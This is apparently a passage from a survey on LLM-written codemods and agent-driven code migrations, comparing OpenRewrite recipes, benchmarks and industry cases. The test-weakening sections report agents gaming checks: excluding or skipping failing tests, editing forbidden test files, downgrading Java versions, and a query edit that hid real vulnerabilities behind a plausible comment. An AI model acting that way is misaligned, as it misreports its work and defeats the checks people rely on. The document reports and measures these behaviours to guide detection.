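*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes SESAA, a system that gives the model more freedom and no patch to learn from. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 starts without any rules and writes queries for Joern, an analyzer that represents a program as a searchable graph. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the results and opens a ticket for each apparent false alarm or missed vulnerability. The agent then revises the query or disputes the ticket,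 and neither model sees the correct answers.

One of the queries looks for XPath injection. XPath is a language for searching XML documents, and a program that pastes a user's text into an XPath expression lets the user alter the search. Passing the text separately, as a named value, is safe. After tickets about such safe calls, the agent excluded every call containing `name=` and explained the reason in a comment. The edit is short and easy to read. As printed, however, it tests the text of the whole call, so the query would also skip this unsafe one:

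`root.xpath("//user[@name='" + user + "']")`

A reviewer who trusted the comment would probably approve the change. The agent's repairs hid real vulnerabilities fairly often. Over eight runs, they removed 665 of the findings with tickets, and 97 of these were real vulnerabilities.

The queries nonetheless averaged an F1 of 0.742 on a benchmark of 1,230 small Python test cases. CodeQL reached 0.70 after tuning with access to the correct answers. Without the second model's criticism, SESAA scored 0.713, a drop that could be due to chance.

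Melo and colleagues also ran a pilot on 12 real Python projects. The agent wrote queries for code from before a vulnerability existed, and the researchers ran them on the version that introduced it. The queries detected 10 of 19 vulnerabilities. In most of these runs, the score based on the second model's judgments had no effect, so the pilot is better evidence of the agent's own ability to anticipate vulnerabilities than of the value of criticism. The agent may also have seen some of the vulnerabilities in its training data.

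### Wasted attention and wrong edits

CyberArk's *Vulnhalla* estimates that a person needs three minutes to review a CodeQL alert. At that rate, reviewing the 3,662 reports that GPT-5.5's rules produced in TyPatch's larger run would take 183 hours, or about 34 minutes for each of the 319 real bugs. That may be a good use of time for the Linux kernel, but a small team might stop reading after the first dozen false alarms.

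A model can instead read the code directly. In 2025, Yang and colleagues considered this too expensive for the whole kernel, but that objection has weakened. InfoQ (2026) reports that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used AI to find five confirmed kernel vulnerabilities. It also cites another security researcher, Thomas Ptacek, who argues that static analyzers leave people with many hypothetical bugs to sort through, while agents can test whether a possible bug is real. Still, developers can run a written rule on every later version of the kernel without paying for a model again.

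False matches would matter much more if these rules also rewrote code. If an engine had automatically applied fixes from GPT-5.5's rules, it would have edited 3,343 places where nothing was wrong. Some of the edits would have been harmless, such as a second check for a null pointer. But a rule for memory leaks could add code to free memory that the program already frees, and freeing the same memory twice is a serious bug.

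## OpenRewrite recipes, written by agents and compared with agents

Several of the wrong edits in earlier sections, such as those the pandas rule made, happened because the engine did not know what type of object it was changing. OpenRewrite, an open-source tool mainly for Java, works out these types before it edits anything. Its users call a codemod a recipe, and OpenRewrite's *Fast, repeatable refactoring for developers* describes a catalogue of ready-made recipes for common migrations and security fixes. The company Moderne maintains the project and sells a platform that runs recipes across thousands of repositories.

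Coding agents can now write OpenRewrite recipes. In a benchmark of 228 Java upgrades, OpenRewrite's human-written upgrade recipe finished at most 7.5% of the projects by itself, while the best agent finished about half by editing the code directly. The benchmark did not test recipes that an agent writes for a particular migration.

### A tree that keeps types and formatting

OpenRewrite turns source code into a Lossless Semantic Tree, which holds more than an ordinary syntax tree. OpenRewrite's *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)* gives this line as an example:

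`logger.info("Hi");`

SLF4J and Logback, two Java logging libraries, both have loggers with an `info` method, so a purely syntactic pattern matches calls to either. OpenRewrite's tree records the type of `logger`, even if another file or project defines that type. The tree also keeps spaces and line breaks, so OpenRewrite can convert it back to text without changing the layout.

OpenRewrite needs the project's dependencies to find the types, much as a compiler does, and sometimes it can't build the tree at all. Comby would still run on such a project because it needs no types. OpenRewrite's *Java LST examples* warns that even with type information, a recipe can edit the tree into code that won't compile.

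### Declarative, Refaster and imperative recipes

OpenRewrite's *Types of recipes* describes three ways to write a recipe. One is the declarative recipe, a YAML list of existing recipes and their settings with no logic of its own.

A Refaster template replaces one expression or statement with another, using short Java methods as patterns. One published template matches `string.substring(0)`, `string.substring(0, string.length())` and `string.toString()`, and replaces each with `string`. Because the parameter has the type `String`, the template doesn't change `toString()` calls on other objects. The replacement does change what happens when `string` is null, because the code no longer stops with an error at that line.

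An imperative recipe is a Java program built around a visitor, an object with a separate method for each kind of tree node. OpenRewrite walks through the tree and calls the method that fits each node. OpenRewrite's *Recipe testing* has an example that makes package names lowercase. Its visitor handles only package declarations, and with shorter variable names its main step is:

```java
String lower = name.toLowerCase();
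if (!name.equals(lower)) {
    doAfterVisit(new ChangePackage(name, lower, true).getVisitor());
}
```

If the name contains capitals, the visitor uses `ChangePackage`, an existing recipe, to rename the package. It lowercases the name with Java's `toLowerCase`, which depends on the computer's language settings and, under Turkish settings, turns a capital I into a dotless ı. The same recipe could therefore rename `com.INFO` differently on two developers' machines, even though the engine is deterministic.

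Each kind of recipe can have before-and-after tests. The author supplies old code and the expected new code, and the test passes if the recipe produces exactly that new code. If the author supplies only the old code, the test passes if the recipe leaves it unchanged, which checks for over-matching. The framework needs the libraries that the old code uses but not those that the new code uses, so a test can pass even if the expected code would not compile in a real project.

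### What a short recipe leaves to its building blocks

OpenRewrite recommends the declarative form whenever it can express the change, and declarative recipes are the quickest to read. The recipe for moving to version 5 of Apache HttpClient, a library for web requests, has only seven entries. Two state an old and a new dependency, and the other five are names of recipes defined elsewhere, such as `UpgradeApacheHttpClient_5_TimeUnit`. That recipe presumably concerns timeouts, but a reader has to open it to learn whether it writes seconds or milliseconds.

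A reviewer who approves the list is therefore mostly approving code they haven't read. This can be reasonable, because many projects share the same small recipes, whose tests are public. Moderne's *Module 2*, a lesson on declarative recipes, describes these small recipes as already vetted for their specific tasks. The vendor's assurance covers how each one works, but not whether a new recipe uses the right one.

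Another example from OpenRewrite's testing guide shows the difference. It replaces the string utilities of Spring, a Java framework, with those of Apache Commons. With the setting names shortened, its main entry is:

```yaml
- ChangeType:
    old: org.springframework.util.StringUtils
    new: org.apache.commons.lang3.StringUtils
```

`ChangeType` replaces references to one class with references to the other, and the guide's test passes because it calls `containsWhitespace`, which both classes have. Both also have a `split` method that takes two strings, but the two methods behave differently. Given `"a,b,c"` and a comma, Spring's version splits only at the first comma and returns `a` and `b,c`, while the Apache version returns `a`, `b` and `c`. The new code still compiles, and the recipe doesn't mention `split`, so a reviewer has to know both libraries or look up which methods the codebase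 calls to catch the change.

### Moderne's Jackson workshop

Moderne offers coding agents a skill called `create-recipe`, a set of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Moderne says the skill covers choosing the kind of recipe, matching methods by type, writing tests and running the result on real repositories. It works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. OpenRewrite's documentation includes a similar skill for Claude. Moderne gives conflicting accounts of why agents need such a skill. On the skill's page, it describes visitors and testing idioms as things agents don't know by default, but in its workshop material it says models already know OpenRewrite reasonably well. Neither source includes measurements, so it's unclear how much the skill helps.

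Moderne's *Overview* introduces a workshop in which developers have an agent write a recipe that migrates code to version 3 of Jackson, a Java library for JSON data. Version 3 renamed many packages, classes and methods. A production recipe for this migration already exists, and the workshop uses it as an answer key. In the planning stage, described in Moderne's *Module 1*, the agent reads Jackson's migration guide and proposes a list of changes without copying from existing recipes. The developer then cuts the list to eight or ten.

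Next, the agent writes tests and builds the recipe. Moderne's *Module 2* of this workshop shows what the declarative part should look like:

| Entries | Building block | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ChangePackage` | `com.fasterxml.jackson` and everything below it becomes `tools.jackson` |
| 2–3 | `ChangeDependency` | Two Jackson dependencies move to version 3 |
| 4–7 | `ChangeType` | Four classes get new names, such as `JsonProcessingException` → `JacksonException` |
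| 8–9 | `ChangeMethodName` | Two methods get new names, such as `writeObject` → `writePOJO` |

As printed, this rule has two faults, although it looks ideal for review and most readers would approve it. One is that the first entry moves everything to the new package, including annotations such as `@JsonProperty`, which Jackson 3 left in the old one. Any class that uses one of these annotations will stop compiling. Reyes and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with `@Nullable`.

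The other fault is the order of the entries. OpenRewrite runs them from top to bottom, and each works on the output of the one before. After the first entry, the class is `tools.jackson.core.JsonProcessingException`, but entry 4 still looks for it under `com.fasterxml.jackson`. The last six entries should therefore find nothing to change. Each line is right by itself, so a reviewer who checks the names against the migration guide, as Moderne recommends, could miss the problem.

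The rest of the workshop would probably expose both faults. One sample test should fail because it expects `JacksonException` in the output. An agent might then change the expected output to make the test pass, and Moderne warns developers to watch for this. The annotation fault would show up later, when the developer runs the recipe on real repositories and checks whether they still compile.

Moderne's *Module 3* covers this last stage. Before running the recipe, the agent searches the repositories and predicts which files the recipe should change, then compares the prediction with the result. This helps catch under-matching because the search doesn't depend on the recipe's patterns, though the same agent may overlook the same usage twice. The developer then runs the production recipe, which has 11 sub-recipes and more than 100 transformations, and compares its diff with the one from the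 agent's recipe. Moderne predicts that the agent's recipe will match the production recipe on the most important changes and mainly miss further renames, but publishes no results from people who tried the exercise. It also acknowledges that a team writing a recipe for its own migration won't have a production recipe to compare against.

Moderne tells developers who write recipes with agents that "human judgment is essential at every step" and that knowing how to write recipes helps in reviewing the agent's. In an imperative recipe, for example, a reviewer should check that each visitor method calls its parent method (`super`), because otherwise OpenRewrite may skip the code nested inside the visited node without reporting an error. Moderne's *Validating recipes at scale* recommends running the recipe on many repositories and opening the combined diff, since a recipe that passes its tests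 can still miss code or change too much. A reviewer who follows this advice reads the recipe, its tests and at least some of the diffs.

### A change specification for four repositories

Moderne's *Module 5*, from another workshop, has the agent write a recipe for a library that has no ready-made recipe. A Spring Boot upgrade fails because four repositories use an old version of QueryDSL, a library for building database queries in Java. The developer or the agent first writes a numbered specification of nine changes, which the agent then turns into a recipe.

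A specification like this can be reviewed before any code exists, and a review would be worthwhile here. Step 7 renames `from(..)` to `selectFrom(..)`, and step 8 replaces `list(..)` with `fetch()`, which takes no arguments. For a query that lists whole customer records, this works. But old code could also ask for a single column:

`query.from(customer).list(customer.name)`

Following the two steps gives this:

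`queryFactory.selectFrom(customer).fetch()`

The new query returns complete customer records, while the old one returned names. The surrounding code needs a list of strings, so it will usually fail to compile. A correct recipe has to move the argument into a `select` call, which a list of old and new method names doesn't show. With only four repositories affected, an agent that edited each query directly might also be quicker, and it would see the expected type.

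### Recipes from pull requests

*OpenRewrite Recipe Assistant* (2025) describes an open-source system, built by a developer who publishes as glebmish, that generates recipes from finished pull requests. The system analyses what the pull request was meant to do, then searches more than 1,000 existing recipes for suitable building blocks. Agents running on Claude write a broad candidate and a narrow one. The system runs both on a clean copy of the code and compares the changed lines with those in the pull request. An agent then uses the mistakes to write a third recipe, and the system keeps whichever of the three scores best.

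Precision here is the share of the recipe's individual changes that also appear in the pull request, and recall is the share of the pull request's individual changes that the recipe reproduces. Over five test runs in November 2025, average precision was 0.90 and average recall was 0.82. One of the five recipes reproduced its pull request exactly. The average run cost $5.42 and took about 17 minutes.

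The round of correction seems to have helped a lot, since the average F1 was 0.51 in the previous version and 0.85 with it. However, these are the developer's own figures, from only five runs. The system also scores each recipe on the pull request it learned from, the same weakness as in Codemod's test. The developer calls the output production-ready, but one exact match in five runs doesn't seem to support that.

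The system only combines existing recipes and can't write imperative ones, which makes it weaker on complicated changes but means that a reviewer never has to read new visitor code. glebmish also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked to apply the same change to about 30 files, tends to improvise a script instead of editing them one by one, and that it is hard to prevent this. Teams that ask for direct edits may therefore be getting codemods without knowing it or having a chance to review them.

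### The upgrade recipe against agents on 228 projects

The most direct comparison between OpenRewrite and agents is *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025). It started with 30,000 popular Java projects and kept those that built on Java 8, failed on Java 17 and had tests covering at least half of the code. After a licence check, 228 remained. Seven models then tried two separate upgrades of each project, from Java 8 to Java 17 and from Java 8 to Java 21. The agents could read and write files, search the web and run the build, for up to 100 steps.

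For comparison, May and colleagues ran OpenRewrite's `UpgradeToJava21`, the only recipe they name for either version. It updates build settings and replaces outdated library calls. On 69 of the 228 projects, OpenRewrite could not build its tree, and these count as failures. The benchmark reports these success rates, with a second row for the 159 projects on which the recipe ran:

| Method | Java 17: compiles | Java 17: success | Java 21: compiles | Java 21: success |
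|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite, all 228 projects | 54.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| OpenRewrite, 159 projects with a tree | 78.0% | 10.1% | 82.4% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 52.3% | 75.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 47.1% | 70.6% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 10.7% | 50.4% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 27.8% | 40.4% | 4.5% |

The percentages correspond to 16 successful projects for Java 17 and 17 for Java 21. Dividing by 159 instead of 228 gives 10.1% and 10.7%, so the missing trees explain little of the gap. Most of the failures came later. For Java 17, about 124 projects compiled after the recipe ran, but 108 of these failed their tests. May and colleagues explain that a recipe can only make changes somebody has written a rule for. If a project depends on a library that doesn't work on the new Java version and has no simple replacement, a person has to finish the migration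 after the recipe runs.

This comparison was uneven in the opposite way to Meta's, because only the direct edits got feedback. An agent could run the tests, read the errors and try again, while the recipe ran once. The recipe was also written for Java projects in general, before anyone chose these 228. May and colleagues note that OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to finish upgrades alone. They also excluded every project that already built on Java 17, including any that needed only a new version number.

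The results show that this existing recipe, by itself, leaves most difficult upgrades unfinished. They provide little evidence about recipes that an agent writes for the job, tests on a few projects and corrects. The closest evidence on that is the experiment by Reyes and colleagues, in which agents wrote Java codemods with tools other than OpenRewrite and repaired fewer than half of the projects.

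### Agents that pass by weakening the tests

An agent told to make the tests pass can also do so by removing failing tests. FreshBrew's prompt forbids deleting tests or commenting them out, but some agents kept tests from running in other ways. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to exclude the two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 edited a test to skip itself on newer versions of Java.

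May and colleagues therefore also measure test coverage, the share of code lines that the tests execute. A migration fails if coverage drops by more than five percentage points. They chose this limit after examining 50 attempts, in which legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points and every drop above five came from a shortcut. The rule also catches faults that the agent didn't intend. After o3-mini upgraded a shop application, for example, a central component no longer loaded. The program caught and logged the error, so the test passed, but coverage fell because much of the code behind that component never ran.

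The rule lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on Java 17 by almost 11 percentage points, or about 25 projects that had passed their tests. It did not lower OpenRewrite's, as one would expect, because a recipe cannot respond to a failing test. Accuracy scores don't capture this advantage of recipes. The rule is lenient, though. Many of the shortcuts that May and colleagues found lowered coverage by less than five points, so some of the agents' remaining successes may rely on similar shortcuts.

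Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, found the same behavior in newer models. They gave agents old projects that no longer worked on current versions of Python or Java. The prompt forbade changes to the tests, but all four models running in Claude Code sometimes changed them anyway. On 193 Python projects, those four and GPT-5.2 in Codex restored between 36.8% and 51.8% of the test suites. When the researchers removed the agents' changes to test files and reran the suites, the four Claude Code systems fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%, while GPT-5.2 kept 49.7%. Kimi K2.5, one of the four, still repaired 41.5% when test edits were blocked from the start.

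### Later benchmarks and combined methods

OpenRewrite did even worse in RepoRescue, where `UpgradeToJava21` repaired 3 of 122 Java projects (2.5%). But Lin and colleagues had first applied the same build changes, such as raising the Java version and upgrading plugins, to all 192 candidates, and excluded the 70 projects this fixed. Recipes are good at such changes, so the 2.5% covers only the projects that needed more than these simple fixes.

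Agents have improved, though results depend heavily on the task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *MigrationBench* that an agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet moved 71.67% of 300 selected projects from Java 8 to Java 17, or 53.33% when it also had to upgrade the dependencies to their latest major versions. Their selection, unlike FreshBrew's, did not exclude projects that already built on Java 17. In *Update from Hell* (2026), GPT-5.5 in Copilot's command-line tool completed 38 of 65 dependency upgrades in Java projects. The graders ran hidden tests after the agent had finished, so it could not raise its score by weakening the visible ones.

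Moving an application to a different framework is much harder. *ScarfBench* (2026) had agents move Java applications between Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. Only 2% of the attempts to move to Jakarta EE passed the behavioural tests, compared with 12% for Spring and 14% for Quarkus. A list of renames wouldn't be enough either. In one of the paper's examples, a three-line Spring interface becomes a 14-line class in Jakarta EE, with handwritten queries replacing those Spring had generated and new settings in separate files.

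For version upgrades, a team can run a recipe first and have an agent finish the job. Liu and colleagues combined static analysis with an agent, which did about as well as the agent alone while using the model 11% less. That reduction is modest, and the bigger benefit may be in review. If the recipe's changes and the agent's edits arrive as separate commits, the reviewer could approve the recipe's changes as a group and concentrate on the agent's edits. In FreshBrew, the recipe got 124 projects to compile on Java 17, but an agent would still have had to edit 108 of them, each in a different way. Spotify had similar leftover work and replaced some of its migration scripts with agents.

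## Spotify, Google and Airbnb: large migrations by direct model edits

Spotify's experience is the best practical case against writing codemods. For years the company ran scripts across thousands of software components, and they worked well for simple changes. For complicated changes, the scripts had to handle so many special cases that few engineers could write them. In 2025 Spotify began giving these changes to a coding agent that follows a written prompt and edits the code directly. Google and Airbnb have also used models to carry out large migrations by direct edits. All three companies report big savings over work by hand, but none compared direct edits with codemods written by a model.

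### Fleet Management and the 20,000-line script

Spotify's Fleet Management system runs a script on many code repositories and opens a pull request wherever the script changes something. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*, these scripts update library versions, edit configuration files and replace calls to outdated methods. Since mid-2024 the system has produced about half of the company's pull requests.

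Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, explained the limits of the scripts in a May 2026 talk (transcribed in Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*). He said that programmers can write even a method call in many ways, and that a script running over millions of lines will encounter every corner case.

Spotify's own example is a script that updates Java libraries in projects built with a tool called Maven. Each project lists its libraries in a file named `pom.xml`, and the simplest entry includes a line like this:

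`<version>2.3.0</version>`

A script can easily replace the number, but it needs extra code for each of the other ways Maven lets a project set a version. A project can write `${audio.version}` in place of the number and define the number elsewhere, share one such variable among several libraries, or inherit the version from another file. Spotify doesn't list the corner cases it met, but its script grew to over 20,000 lines.

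That is as much text as the diffs for 10,000 one-line replacements, so reading the script would be no easier than reading the diffs. This comparison slightly understates the script's value, because Spotify can reuse it for every new library version, and a reviewer has to read only what has changed in it since the last review. A script written for a single migration doesn't have this advantage.

Two Spotify engineers said at a software conference in March 2026 that scripts had cut the time to migrate 70% of the fleet from nearly a year to under a week, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). The other 30% had so many edge cases that migrations often stayed unfinished, leaving old and new versions in use side by side.

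### A prompt in place of the script

In February 2025 Spotify began testing agents for this work. An engineer now describes the change in a prompt, and the agent, called Honk, edits each repository. Fleet Management still selects the repositories, opens the pull requests and tracks their progress.

The second part of *Background Coding Agents*, Spotify's series of posts about Honk, describes an early home-made agent that had 10 turns per session and three retries. It could change a single line or a setting, but it often ran out of turns or lost track of the task when a change spread across several files. Spotify then switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for about 50 migrations.

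By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. Some replaced older Java data classes with records, a compact form available in newer versions of Java. Others moved data pipelines to a new library version that had incompatible changes.

Spotify estimates that the agent saved 60–90% of the time needed to write the code by hand. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* uses the top of that range in its title. However, manual work is a weak baseline, because scripts had already cut the time to migrate most of the fleet from nearly a year to a week, although that is calendar time and not hours of work. To justify direct edits over codemods, Spotify would have to compare the agent with a script for the same change, including review time.

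Spotify's most striking example has the same problem. *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (Spotify, 2026) says that a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days, and that such migrations used to take hundreds of teams weeks or months. It doesn't say how many edits people had to correct, or whether scripts made some of the edits.

When a model edits code directly, the prompt is the only text that describes the whole migration, so a reviewer can read it much like a rule. Spotify prefers long, fixed prompts because its engineers can version-control and test them. But a reviewer who approves the prompt still can't know exactly what edits the model will make, so somebody has to check the resulting diffs.

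At the conference, Spotify's engineers said that prompts also become complicated and full of conditions when a codebase is varied. Spotify warns against prompts that try to cover every case, because they fail when the agent meets something unexpected. Unlike a script, though, an agent may handle a case that the prompt's author never mentioned, although it may also guess wrong.

### 240 pull requests for 1,800 pipelines

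One migration at Spotify shows how detailed a prompt may have to be. The company wanted to retire two user datasets. About 1,800 data pipelines, programs that read and process data on a schedule, used them directly. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how one team used Honk to switch the pipelines to new versions of the datasets.

The team first had Claude turn a migration guide for engineers into instructions for the agent, Honk. These instructions had gaps, and Honk often chose the wrong new field to replace an old one. It did much better once the team added tables listing every replacement. For fields that required judgment, the team instructed Honk to leave the code unchanged and add a comment linking to the guide.

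A table of old and new names is close to a transformation rule, and an engine could apply it to simple database queries. Queries that combine two tables would be harder. Suppose the new user dataset renames `country` to `home_country`, and a query also reads a table of concerts with its own `country` field. A rule that matches only the name would change both, so the engine would need to know which fields each table has. Honk had the same difficulty because it could not look up that information at the time and had to rely on the prompt.

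The team gave up on pipelines written with Scio, a flexible framework that teams use in very different ways. It completed 240 pull requests for the other two frameworks. One pull request may cover several pipelines, and Spotify doesn't report how many of the 1,800 it migrated this way.

Most of these repositories also lacked tests that run when the code is built, so the agent couldn't check its work, and the teams that owned the pipelines tested the changes by hand. Spotify estimates that Honk saved 10 weeks of engineering work, but it gives the same estimate for doing the entire migration manually. The savings figure therefore doesn't seem to account for the Scio pipelines, the time spent on the prompt or the owners' testing.

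### Builds, tests and a model as judge

Where projects do have tests, Spotify relies on them to catch bad edits. The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes "verifiers" that format the code, build it and run its tests. The system chooses verifiers for each project, for example by looking for a `pom.xml` file. The agent receives a short summary of any errors and can try again, but it can't open a pull request until all the verifiers pass.

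Like the agents in the FreshBrew benchmark, however, early versions of Honk took shortcuts, such as commenting out failing tests or moving a project back to an older version of Java. Spotify therefore had a second model compare each diff with the prompt. Over thousands of sessions, this judge rejected about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected itself about half the time, so about one session in eight never passed this check.

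Spotify had not measured how often the judge was right. By March 2026 it had removed the judge, which had been blocking valid changes, and found that verification steps in the prompt were enough for newer models.

Spotify considers a wrong edit that passes every check the most serious kind of failure, because reviewers are unlikely to spot it among thousands of changes. Its migration to Java records provides a possible example. Many of the old classes used AutoValue, a library that generates routine code. Suppose an agent replaces one of them with this record:

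`record Track(String title, int seconds) {}`

The AutoValue version throws an error if code creates a track without a title, unless the programmer has marked the title as optional. The record allows a missing title, so the program may fail much later, when it tries to display the title. The new code compiles, and a test that uses only complete tracks will pass.

A reviewer who noticed this fault in a codemod could fix it in every class with one correction, as with SPELL's encryption rule. An agent could be prompted to preserve the check, but a reviewer would still have to look at each class to make sure it had.

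Automatic checks can also miss a bad change when no model is involved. Singer, Spotify's head of technology, reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that an automated library upgrade in 2026 passed the company's checks and then failed in production, affecting users. Singer doesn't say whether a script or an agent made the change, and scripts have long handled such upgrades. Spotify has since begun to strengthen its safeguards, expand its ability to undo changes and schedule automated changes for the owning team's working hours.

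### More pull requests than people can review

Spotify's published figures are easy to confuse, because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | All automated pull requests merged through Fleet Management by May 2026, most of them from scripts |
| 652,000 | Automated pull requests in 2024, before Honk |
| More than 1,500 | Honk's merged pull requests by November 2025 |
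| 1,000 every 10 days | Honk's pace in March 2026 |
| 76% | Rise in the frequency of all pull requests, as reported in May 2026 |

The figure for 2024 comes from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the publicity around Honk. At its March 2026 pace, Honk would produce about 36,500 pull requests a year, or 6% of that total. The 76% increase mostly reflects engineers using AI tools in their daily work, of which Honk's migrations are only a part. The increase has continued, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that monthly merged changes have more than doubled.

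Gustavsson said that the excessive number of pull requests had become one of developers' most frequent complaints, and the engineers at the March conference likewise named review as the new bottleneck. To reduce the load, Spotify approves some safe changes automatically and has proposed letting the engineer who runs a migration approve its pull requests. Under that proposal, one person would write the prompt and approve all the edits. This is similar to approving a codemod, except that the prompt doesn't guarantee that the edits follow a single pattern.

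The older scripts gave reviewers much less work. Fleet Management automatically merged the vast majority of its 2.5 million pull requests without human review. This was possible partly because the changes were simple and had to pass tests, and partly because scripts, unlike agents, are deterministic.

### Google's larger ID numbers

Google reports in more detail how much work people still do after a model has edited the code. Its advertising software identifies customers, campaigns and other items by number. Many of these IDs used a 32-bit format, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, and Google was running out of numbers. Changing one ID to 64 bits could affect hundreds of files, and one earlier migration done by hand had taken about two years.

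Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system that three developers used to migrate 39 IDs in 12 months. They illustrate the problem with an invented toy shop. This line has to change because `int` is a 32-bit type:

`final int toyId = toy.getToyId();`

In the new version, `long` replaces `int`. Another line needs a less obvious change:

`return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);`

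The number 31 is the position of the first bit in a 32-bit number, so it has to become 63. The code compiles either way, and nothing in the number connects it to the ID. Ziftci and colleagues argue that programmers write such code in too many ways for a team to predict them all and maintain a rule for each. A model can read the file and work out what 31 means.

The system combines the model with conventional tools. It first searches an index of Google's code for every reference to the ID, then for references to those references, up to five steps away. Simple rules sort the results into places that need a change, places that don't and places that need a closer look. The model then receives each file with the relevant lines marked and makes up to three attempts to edit it.

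Each edited file goes through six checks:

1. The model has returned an answer.
2. The edit changes more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The file is valid code, and its syntax tree differs from the original.
4. The model, when asked, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The existing tests pass.

Files that failed went to a developer. The developers also read every change, corrected it where needed and sent it to the code's owners. 306 reviewers from 149 teams took part, so most probably saw only a few of the 595 changes. This spread out the work of reading diffs, but most reviewers couldn't tell whether a mistake in their own code had also occurred elsewhere.

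The model produced 74.45% of the changes, but people edited more than half of those afterwards:

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 35.97% |
| The model, then a developer | 229 | 38.48% |
| A developer alone | 152 | 25.55% |

Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, also report that in most cases people had to undo at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary. Some of these edits only reformatted the code or added a comment.

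The developers estimated that the system halved the total time for a migration. They did not measure the time, and they had helped to improve the system, which may have influenced their judgment. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison with other methods.

Google has since tried direct edits on code that has no tests. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that move machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, another Google library. A planner divides the work, and other models judge the result. Spotify's experience with its judge suggests that a team should check such judgments against human ones before relying on them.

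### The same test migration at Airbnb and Slack

Airbnb used direct edits to replace Enzyme, an outdated testing tool that about 3,500 of its test files relied on, with React Testing Library. Airbnb's website uses React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces from components such as buttons and forms. Enzyme tests can inspect a component's internals, while React Testing Library works with what appears on the page, so migrating a test often takes more than renaming methods.

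Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes a pipeline that handled each file separately. The model rewrote the file, and the pipeline then ran the tests, a linter and a type checker. If a check failed, the model received the errors and tried again. Prompts for difficult files grew to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens and included up to 50 related files.

The first large run converted 75% of the files in four hours. Over the next four days, engineers looked for common errors in small samples, improved the prompts and scripts, and reran the remaining files, which raised the share to 97%. Some files needed 50 to 100 attempts. People then finished just under 100 files by hand in another week. The project took six weeks, compared with an estimate of a year and a half for manual work.

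Covey-Brandt says little about how people reviewed the converted files, although tests are an unusually risky thing to convert in this way. In most migrations, the tests can reveal a bad edit, but here the model was editing the tests themselves. Suppose an old test checks that a button is disabled:

`expect(wrapper.find('button').prop('disabled')).toBe(true)`

A model that can't get the new version to work might settle for this:

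`expect(screen.getByRole('button')).toBeInTheDocument()`

The new test checks only that the button exists. It passes, and the linter and type checker report no problems. Airbnb says it preserved the tests' purpose and code coverage, but coverage wouldn't reveal this fault because both versions run the same component. A better check would be to deliberately break the component, for example by enabling the button, and see whether the converted test fails.

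Slack faced the same migration, with more than 15,000 test cases, and tried a codemod first. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* reports that the company's code used 65 different Enzyme methods, and `find` alone appeared 13,244 times. Engineers wrote rules by hand for the 10 most common methods and other obvious patterns. The codemod left a comment with advice where no rule applied. It converted 45% of the code in the files that Slack chose for evaluation.

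Further rules would have been hard to write, because the right replacement for `find` can depend on what the component displays. One new method looks for an element by its role, such as "button", and another looks for it by a label that programmers add for testing. The test file doesn't show which of these the element has.

Slack then tried Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, which converted 40–60% without help from the codemod. In the final version, the codemod ran first, and the model received the partly converted file, the original test, and a record of what each component displayed. This version converted 80% of the code correctly in nine files that people checked by hand.

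The improvement can't all be due to the codemod, since the model also received new information about the page. Performance was much worse in a larger sample, where only about 500 of 2,300 test cases ran and passed. Airbnb later converted 97% of its files using newer models and many more attempts, and it didn't describe using a codemod, so a model may no longer need this kind of help to get the edits right. The codemod could still save reviewers time, because they could check its 10 sets of rules instead of every line it changed.

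### A short rule for the regular cases

Spotify objected to scripts mainly because they took special expertise to write and because they became too complicated when they had to cover every case. The first objection is weaker now that models can write many codemods themselves. The second remains, because a 20,000-line script is just as hard to review if a model wrote it.

But a codemod doesn't have to cover every case. As with OpenRewrite's upgrade recipes, a team could use a short rule for the regular places and have an agent edit the others. In Google's toy shop, for example, a Comby rule could handle the simplest lines with this pattern:

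`int :[[name]] = :[[toy]].getToyId();`

The template would be the same line with `long` instead of `int`. The double brackets limit each hole to a single word. Once the variable has the new type, the Java compiler reports an error wherever the program passes it to code that accepts only an `int`, and the agent can work through those errors. The line with the number 31 causes no error, so the team would still need Google's list of references to find it.

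If, for illustration, the rule fit 700 of 1,000 places, the reviewer would read two lines of Comby, check the dry run and then read 300 diffs instead of 1,000. Spotify's scripts covered 70% of its fleet, but some of those scripts may have been long, and a short rule might cover less.

When the work is divided this way, the team should keep the rule's pattern narrow. A missed place does little harm if the agent handles it afterwards, but a wrong match puts a bad edit among changes that nobody plans to read closely.

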